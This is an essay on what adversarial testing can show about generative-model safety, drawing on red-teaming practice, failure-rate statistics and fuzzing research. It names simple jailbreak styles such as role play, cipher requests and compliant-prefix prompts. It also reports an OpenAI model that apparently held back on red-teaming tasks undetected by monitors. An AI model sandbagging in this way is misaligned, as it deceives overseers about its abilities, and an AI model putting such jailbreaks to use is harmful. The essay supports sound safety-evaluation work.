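# How much adversarial testing establishes that a generative model is safe

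## Adversarial testing and the claims made from it

A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text, images or code on request. Much of what it has learned is useful to people such as nurses and network engineers, but in a few areas the same knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants to spread a disease or shut down a hospital. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its flaws. Developers do this before release, or let others do it, to see whether the safeguards hold. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s in exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour.

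Developers and governments also treat attackers' failure to break a model as evidence that the model is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on who the attackers were, what they attacked, how long they tried, and which of several different conclusions one wants to draw.

### How developers guard a model

A developer can guard a model against misuse with several layers of protection. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. In monitoring, the developer later reviews records of use for patterns of misuse and shuts down the attacks it finds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth", on the reasoning that each layer will sometimes fail and that an attacker has to get past all of them. In a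 later post, Anthropic adds access controls, which limit who may use a model or some of its abilities.

A classifier blocks some harmless requests and allows some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and accepts the complaints, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through. Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that refused everything would pass every test of its safeguards, so a good result means little unless one also knows what the model still agrees to do.

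A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Simple examples listed by Lin and colleagues include role play, requests written in cipher, and prompts that supply the first words of a compliant answer ("Sure, here is") for the model to continue. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifier only within the safety margin, where the model's help is unlikely to do harm.

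Test organizers choose what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that would get answers to all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to all five of its questions, from a fresh conversation and without setting off the company's moderation. A prompt that unlocked nine of the ten questions would have failed the 2025 challenge, so a report that nobody found a universal jailbreak does not rule out that somebody found one that worked on most of the questions.

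Safeguards matter more when the model behind them can do more harm. Testers measure that ability separately, and it has grown quickly. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult practice network yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body.

### Who does the attacking

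Developers do much of the testing themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) comes from Microsoft's internal team, which had by then attacked more than a hundred of the company's products. Developers also hire contractors, including specialists in biology or national security and crowdworkers paid by the hour. Staff have a conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it.

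Governments also test models, mostly by agreement with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in arrangements with the US government. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal vetting for up to 30 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. Access can also lapse, and in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

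Other attackers come through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000. A growing share of the work is automated, with one model generating an attack, then revising and retrying it when the target refuses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a campaign against three Anthropic models, using four families of attack, 7,826 harmful aims and hundreds of thousands of attempts. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judging models classified it as a success.

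Some testers can only type into a chat window, while others have the model's internal parameters or a version with the safeguards removed. The attack surface is all the routes by which an attacker can reach a system (prompts, files, images, connected tools, further training). The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the model alone from attacks on the whole system built around it, and recommends testing for both. A team that only types questions into a chat window, even for a month, learns almost nothing about attacks hidden in an uploaded file.

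### The discovery curve

In an invented example, a team attacks one model for 320 hours and keeps a running count of the distinct flaws it finds.

| Total hours spent | Distinct flaws found so far | Hours per new flaw since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 8 |
| 160 | 33 | 40 |
| 320 | 34 | 160 |

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against testing effort. This one climbs steeply and then flattens. The flattening is called saturation, and it means that further effort of the same kind finds little that is new. The discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of flaw, has become very small. A natural conclusion is that the model had about 35 flaws and that the team has found nearly all of them.

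The team may have found nearly all the model's flaws, but the table would look the same if the model had 35 flaws within this team's reach and 300 outside it. If everyone on the team typed in English, a newcomer who started hiding requests inside pictures in hour 321 might quickly find nine flaws, and the curve would turn upward again. Saturation is therefore specific to both the system and the way it is attacked. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly argues that repeating an exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers assemble the testers in the same way each time. Feffer and colleagues also found that testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

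The number of flaws found depends on how testers group similar attacks. Fifty rewordings of one trick could count as one flaw or fifty, and the curve flattens much sooner if they count as one. Developers also tend to repair flaws during testing, so the early and late rows come from tests of somewhat different systems.

### Three claims that a failed attack might support

When a developer announces that expert testers could not break its new model, a listener might take this to mean that these testers found no flaw in the time they had (the record claim), that finding one would take an attacker at least a certain amount of effort (the effort claim), or that no flaw exists (the absence claim). These claims need very different evidence.

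The record claim is about the past, and a good enough log can establish it. The log has to record which version of the model the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, which parts of the attack surface they tried, how many hours they spent, what instructions they had, and what counted as a success. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attempts on which an attack works, but Lin and colleagues note that studies disagree about what "works" means. Some search the answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I am sorry", and others ask a second model to judge. The phrase search counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal, even when it also contains no usable information and any sensible judge would call the attack a failure.

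A log of failed attacks is also uninformative if the testers were weak or were not trying. With human testers, this depends on skill and pay. Automated testers can underperform too. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that an OpenAI model had done so on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. One remedy is to run the same attackers against several models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI did this under identical conditions. Two models withstood the attacks, while the attackers broke two others for under $300 each. Those successes show that the attackers were able to break some models, which makes their failure against the first two informative.

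A successful attack says more about the cost of breaking a model than a failed one does. If a tester breaks a model for $300, a break costs at most $300. But a tester who spends $300,000 and fails has not shown that a break costs more than that, because someone with a better idea might manage it in an afternoon. Inferring a minimum cost from a failure requires a threat model and some reason to think that the testers were at least as able as the attackers it describes. Estimates of how likely a flaw is to survive a given run of failed tests are only as good as the match between the tests and real attacks. The first person to find a universal jailbreak also bears the whole cost of finding it, while anyone who reads about it afterwards bears almost none. This is why Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks gives separate scores for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique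 and how much effort it takes to use.

Adversarial testing cannot show that no prompt will elicit harmful output. A prompt of a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10<sup>500</sup> forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but gibberish is not guaranteed to be harmless, and no team will ever try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Ruling out harmful output would require a proof that covered every input and a complete definition of harm. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

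A company can distinguish between what testers found, how expensive jailbreaks are to produce, and whether any exist. Anthropic did so in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that it had aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce, and that it suspected no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance. A hurried reader will remember the thousands of hours and may miss the company's doubt about perfect resistance.

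### How loosely testers have defined and reported their work

Even the record claim, the most modest of the three, requires a log that few developers used to publish. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming. The exercises tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a set of models that the public attacked at the DEF CON hacker conference. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". That description does not specify who should test, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings.

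The six exercises varied accordingly. Crowdworkers and conference visitors got 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert efforts ran for six or seven months. Only three exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only one to a full set of attacks, which numbered 38,961. No developer disclosed the full cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often found it hard to tell whether the problems had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". They still saw value in the work, because in every case it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This supports using red teaming to find flaws, but not to certify that a model has none.

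They asked that every report state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model had gone through. They also wrote a longer list of questions for testers to settle before, during and after an exercise.

Reporting has improved unevenly since then. OpenAI sets the pass mark for its bounties in advance and publishes it. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and instructions planted in material the model reads. It also includes evaluations by AISI and by the outside group Apollo Research. There is still no common standard. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, repeats the 2024 complaint that guidelines and reporting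 standards are missing.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current practice. It reviews 228 exercises and methods to see what instructions the attackers received. Some publications print the instructions in full, some withhold them for fear of misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing it. Missing instructions matter because an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", in the paper's words, and because instructions change the results. In 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, with the attacking model and its method held constant, 21.7% of attempts succeeded under instructions that contained worked examples and 14.4% under instructions without them. The examples came with particular templates, so something else in those templates may account for part of the gap. On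 one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attempts succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general terms, and 5.3% when they asked specifically for directions for making the poison ricin. The attackers were language models, and human testers may respond differently. Still, a developer that doesn't publish its instructions could halve its reported success rate by rewording them, and readers would be unable to tell.

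Disclosure has declined in some places. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty a private programme whose participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that only the companies choosing to take part would know the details.

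## What a test that finds nothing shows

Suppose a developer publishes a complete log of 3,000 attacks on its model, and none of the attacks worked. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 10,000, because 3,000 tests would miss a failure that rare about three times in four. The log does rule out high failure rates.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single test produces a failure. Assume that p is the same for every test and that the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

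(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is very close to 3/n.

By the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can claim a death rate below about 10%, but not below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley.

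For 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The exact number of tests needed for that bound is 2,995, according to the documentation for reliability, a software library for engineers. If people use the model a million times a day in ways that resemble the tests, a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day, and the test results are consistent with either that many failures or none.

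| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test would find no failures less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test. A developer that ran 3,000 tests on each of 20 versions of a model, all with a failure rate of 0.1%, could expect about one version to show no failures by luck, and publishing only that result would be misleading.

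The bound also applies only to the whole mix of attacks. If the 3,000 attacks cover 30 dangerous subjects equally, each subject gets 100 attacks, and the bound for any one subject is 3%.

If attack number 2,900 succeeds and the developer fixes the flaw, the developer can't carry on counting as if the failure had never happened. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

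### Kinds of flaw not yet seen

The rule of three uses only the number of tests. When tests do find flaws, how often each one recurs helps indicate how many remain. If nearly every flaw has turned up many times, the testers have probably found most of what they are able to find, but if most have turned up only once, there are probably plenty more.

The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next test finds a new kind of flaw, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If a team makes 2,000 attacks and finds 12 kinds of flaw, five of them only once, the estimate is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. The team should then expect to make about 400 more attacks before finding a new kind. The estimate is rough because five is a small count, and another 2,000 attacks on the same model might have found two or nine kinds exactly once.

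The estimate comes from a short calculation. If each test has probability q of hitting a certain kind of flaw, the chance that exactly one of n tests hits it is n × q × (1 − q)<sup>n−1</sup>, because any one of the tests could be the hit and the other n − 1 must miss. Dividing by n leaves q × (1 − q)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is also the chance that n − 1 tests miss the flaw and the next one finds it. Adding this up over every kind of flaw, known and unknown, gives the discovery probability. The team does not need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is. Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through the Enigma machine.

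Many kinds of flaw can remain even when the discovery probability is low. A related formula from ecology, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. It takes the number already found and adds the square of the number seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. In the example that is 12 + 25/4, or about 18, so roughly six kinds remain undiscovered, each rare under this team's way of attacking. Chao1 is designed as a lower bound, so the real number may well be higher.

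If no attack succeeds, however, the number of flaws seen once is zero, so the estimated discovery probability is zero too. Taken literally, that would mean a single clean test proves the model flawless. To use the method when a test finds no flaws, a tester has to count something else.

### Software testing as species discovery

Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, works on fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), he recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of remaining risk. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

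The alternative, set out in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), treats a tester as an ecologist. An ecologist who wants to know how many insect species live in a forest catches a sample, sorts it, and uses the rare species in it to estimate how many remain uncaught. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect. Its species can be any distinct behaviour that a tool can recognize, such as the path the input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. Inputs take many different paths even when few cause crashes, so a campaign with no crashes still yields thousands of species to count.

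Residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared so far. If a crash on a familiar path counts as a separate species, every untriggered bug belongs to a species that fuzzing has not yet found. The chance of triggering a bug therefore cannot exceed the chance of finding a new species, which the Good-Turing method estimates.

Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would find a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths within its reach. After 24 hours only 95 paths had been found exactly once, the estimated probability of finding a new path had fallen to about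 eight in ten million, and the estimated share of paths found had risen to 98%. The fuzzer found little more in the other six days, and libjpeg-turbo never crashed.

The time since the last discovery, which testers often rely on, would have been a poor guide to how rare new paths had become. After 12 hours of testing, the last discovery was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours, it was only 31 seconds old, although new paths were by then about ten times rarer.

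For the crash rate alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three divided by 63.6 million, or about one in 21 million, which is some 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The Good-Turing figure is higher because it covers every kind of new behaviour, most of it harmless. It is more useful for judging how much of the program the campaign has yet to explore, which matters if the bugs are in unexplored code.

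Böhme then fuzzed six widely used programs, running ten 100-hour campaigns on each. On a small program that reads the JSON data format, the fuzzer had found an estimated 99% of reachable paths within six hours, and the next 42 hours added only 45 paths to the 2,612 it already had. On libxml2, which reads a more complicated format, the estimate was 57% after six hours and only 66% after 100. When he extended those campaigns to 800 hours, the average number of paths rose from about 7,700 to 10,800. After four days of fuzzing, the estimated discovery probability differed between programs by a factor of up to 10,000, so four days of testing that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence about one program than about another.

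Some of the plateaus were false. In the first 18 hours on libjpeg-turbo, discovery levelled off early, which made the estimate of the total number of paths too low. After about 65 hours, one campaign jumped from roughly 2,000 paths to 2,500. Jumps like this can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a fixed value that a file must contain before a program will process the rest of it. Until then, the code that handles the rest of the file can't be inferred from the counts of rare paths.

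Good-Turing estimates can also be far too high, because a single input can reach many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program in which 100 test runs leave 1,021 pieces of code that only one run has reached. The estimate is then 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. On four real programs with known bugs, the usual method overstated the risk of hitting a bug by average factors of roughly 125 to 3,560, and theirs by factors of roughly 40 to 350.

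To apply any of this to a language model, testers must decide what counts as a species. The model performs much the same sequence of arithmetic for every prompt, so the path through the code will not distinguish a refusal from a recipe for poison. Testers would have to sort the answers by content instead, and finer sorting produces more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate.

### Attackers who choose and learn

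All these calculations describe the process that generated the tests. If a team takes 100 attacks and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the rewordings of each attack will mostly succeed or fail together. The results are then closer to those of 100 independent tests than of 3,000, so the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

The tests must also resemble the use that the bound is meant to cover. For ordinary use, a developer can achieve this by drawing test requests at random from real traffic. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

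Deliberate attacks are even harder to rule out by testing, because an attacker does not pick requests at random. A phrase that unlocks a model completely might turn up in only one ordinary request in a trillion. Three million requests sampled from real traffic would almost certainly not contain it. If none of them produced a failure, the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate in ordinary use below one in a million, but the rate would be 100% for an attacker who had learned the phrase.

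Böhme therefore claims only that a fuzzing campaign that finds no flaws can bound the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer will find one the tester missed. The campaign provides no evidence about flaws the fuzzer cannot trigger, such as a phone app's failure on a low battery when the fuzzer cannot simulate that condition.

Attackers also learn from failure, as do the more effective fuzzers, which record what code each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code. The chance of finding a given bug then rises as the search goes on, which breaks the assumption that p stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, and found that estimators built for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusts these estimators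 may stop too early, because reaching the intended level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an attack must get past three obstacles, and a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of the first two and a 1 in 10 chance of passing the third. An attacker who starts afresh every time succeeds once in ten million attempts. One who can see which obstacle stopped the last attempt and keeps whatever worked needs about 2,000 attempts to get past the first two. After those 2,000 failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, but the next attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. Attackers get this kind of feedback when a model's refusals identify which part of a request triggered them.

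The 2021 paper introduced two new classes of estimator meant to correct the bias, so that an engineer could stop testing "with confidence". Lee and Böhme later compared one version of each on eight programs. The first uses only what has happened since the fuzzer's last discovery, and it understated the discovery probability at least a hundredfold on every program. The second combines separate estimates for each input that the fuzzer builds on. Its estimates were typically too high by a factor of about 70, which fell to about 30 after a correction for overlapping discoveries. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate can lead someone to release a dangerous product.

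A simpler solution is to count each attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker learned from earlier attempts. Attackers who work separately are much closer to independent than one attacker's successive attempts, but counting this way makes n far smaller. If 20 separate teams each attack a model for a month and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 14%.

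### Judges that miss failures

A test may also find nothing because the tool that checks the results does not recognize the kind of flaw that was triggered. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can trigger a flaw without anyone noticing for this reason. Memory errors are easy to detect automatically, but a run in which an input gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers may look normal.

A judge that misses some failures loosens the bound from the rule of three. If it detects a share s of real failures, it reports failures at a rate of s × p, so n tests with no reported failures bound s × p at 3/n and p at 3/(s × n). With 3,000 such tests, the bound on p is 0.1% if the judge detects every failure, 0.2% if it detects half, and 1% if it detects one in ten. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

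Strict rules for counting a success make this worse. The automated campaign against three Anthropic models described earlier required at least four of five judging models to agree. If each judge recognized 80% of real successes, independently of the others, four or more would agree on only 74% of them, and the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4/n. But judges built from similar models tend to miss the same things, and all five might miss an answer in an unusual code or language.

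Testers can measure s by planting known failures in the log. If 50 are planted and the judge catches them all, the rule of three implies that it may still miss up to 6% of failures. This bound holds only if the planted failures are as hard to recognize as the ones real attackers produce.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

For some systems, even three million clean tests would be far too few. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that meeting this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

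In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would take 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure also has a better than even chance of passing a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures would reduce the risk of error to an acceptable level, but it would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

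Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours. By the same reasoning, the observer should give a model that has withstood 3,000 independent attacks a 50% chance of withstanding the next 3,000. If the target is a million hours without failure but the budget allows only a thousand hours of testing, the observer must essentially have believed before the test that the program would meet the target.

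That belief would have to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini considered the possible sources. One is the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%, which still leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. Another source is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to be enough.

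Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem with redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm this independence without watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

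Developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. If a model refuses 99% of attacks and a separate classifier blocks 99%, the share that gets past both could be anything up to one in 100. It would be one in 10,000 if the two failed independently, but a request written in cipher may be hard for both. Developers can measure the combined rate only by attacking the two together.

One reply to these arguments is that much more testing is now feasible. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but they thought the main doubt had moved to whether the simulation and the judge of its results were trustworthy. The same shift applies to language models, since an automated attacker can easily run 300,000 attempts, and the weak points are then the choice of attacks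 and the judging of the results. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the hard limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

Another reply is to stop trying to measure failure rates and certify a product because its makers followed good practice. Aviation regulators did roughly this. According to *Design for Validation*, the British authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Some engineers justified this approach on the grounds that such low failure rates are impossible to measure. Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much good practice improves reliability, and that a calculation is useful if it exposes weak grounds for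 confidence.

A more constructive approach is to look for evidence that a component has no faults at all, which is plausible if it is simple enough. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that uses such evidence, in which a complex system does the work and a very simple one beside it can step in to prevent an accident. If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor puts the chance that the simple one contains any fault at 1%, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The two figures can be multiplied because the 1% is the chance that a fault exists, not how often it causes a failure. No language model or learned classifier is close to simple enough for this argument, but a rule that cuts off an account after a fixed number of blocked requests might be.

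The last resort is to design the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under draft British guidance for the nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

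## How bug discovery slows under automated software testing

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, worked out what a company whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs would gain by running it on more computers. They imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, then fuzzes it for another month on 2.5 million machines and finds five serious bugs. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines should find at most five more.

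### The exponential cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk based their estimate on experiments with nearly 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of processor time. They used two fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, and on 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability. AFL ran on six programs, for 90 days on libxml2 and 96 hours on each of the others. They counted the bugs found and measured coverage, or how much of a program's code the test inputs had reached.

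They simulated extra machines by taking the records of ordinary campaigns and dividing each recorded time by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

In most of the experiments, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new bugs or newly reached pieces of code. A steady increase in the number of new bugs found in a fixed time therefore requires exponentially more machines. Gains were smaller for some programs, such as the network tool Wireshark, on which 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Finding the same bugs again is much faster with more machines. Dividing the times by 512 shows that 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in five hours and 40 minutes. The exponential requirement is based on the shape of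 the discovery curves, which the experiments measured.

Böhme and Falk compare searching for bugs to collecting baseball cards. Suppose the most common card turns up in one packet in 10, the second most common in one in 20, the third in one in 40, and so on without end.

| Packets opened | Different cards found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 11 |
| 1,024,000 | 18 |

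Each card on the list is half as common as the one before it. If the collector opens twice as many packets, each card becomes as likely to turn up as the one before it was, so the collector gains one card. A friend who wants only the first eight cards and opens packets twice as fast will have them in half the time.

The same arithmetic means that a defender can fix every bug they find and still leave some for an attacker who tries no harder. Suppose bugs are spread like these cards, and a defender makes 1,000 attempts and fixes everything they expose. An attacker who then makes 1,000 attempts with the same fuzzer will find, on average, one bug that the defender missed, and has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Those odds hardly change if both sides make a million attempts. Böhme and Falk put the chance lower in their Google example, at 15% or less for an attacker with twice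 Google's machines. That looks like a slip, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase works out at about three-quarters of a bug per doubling.

The exponential growth in testing effort depends on some bugs being far rarer than others. If an album had 100 cards, all equally common, a collector would have about 99 of them after 500 packets and would soon complete the album. Böhme and Falk reproduced their results in a simulation with a few very common bugs and many rare ones. They offer the simulation as an explanation, not a proof.

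Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, challenged the assumption that several machines can at best match one machine that runs for longer. They gave their own distributed fuzzer and a single-core AFL the same total computing time on 12 programs. On average, the distributed fuzzer found 9% more paths through the code with four core-hours and 28% more with 128 core-hours. They attribute the gain to how AFL doubles its effort on an input that leads to a new path. Two cores that reach the same new path at the same time both double their effort, whereas a single core processes the inputs in turn and doubles its effort only once. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might undermine the law.

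A 28% advantage makes little difference when each new bug takes twice as much computing as the last, and on two of the 12 programs the distributed fuzzer was still behind at 128 core-hours. The same study's single-core figures give a better reason to doubt Böhme and Falk's law. On FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, AFL found 248 more paths when its time doubled from four hours to eight. The next three doublings added 484, 903 and 2,084. Under the law, those gains should have stayed level or shrunk. Böhme and Falk also saw an unexpected late rise in libxml2. Their law describes many programs fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict the results for any one of them.

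### Fuzzing code that keeps changing

Unlike the programs in these experiments, real software keeps changing, so OSS-Fuzz tests each project in short sessions, usually one a day, for as long as the project takes part. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million of these sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and stayed close to a median of 2.19% over the next two thousand or so. At that rate, daily fuzzing finds a bug in a typical project on about eight days a year.

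Many of these later bugs were probably introduced recently. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77% of the bugs came from recent changes to the code. Their own data are consistent with this, since coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug but in only 39% of those that did not. Coverage had fallen in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, probably because developers had just added a lot of code that the fuzzer did not yet reach. A low, steady rate of discovery can therefore mean that developers are adding bugs about as fast as the fuzzer finds them, and it is weak evidence of how many old bugs remain.

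Median coverage across all projects rose almost without interruption as sessions accumulated, but the typical project showed no such trend. The median correlation between a project's coverage and its number of sessions was 0.006, where 1 would mean a steady rise and −1 a steady fall. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the correlation was −0.99 because the code kept growing while the fuzzer executed about the same number of lines. The overall median may have risen because only long-standing projects have thousands of sessions, and those projects may have had better coverage to begin with.

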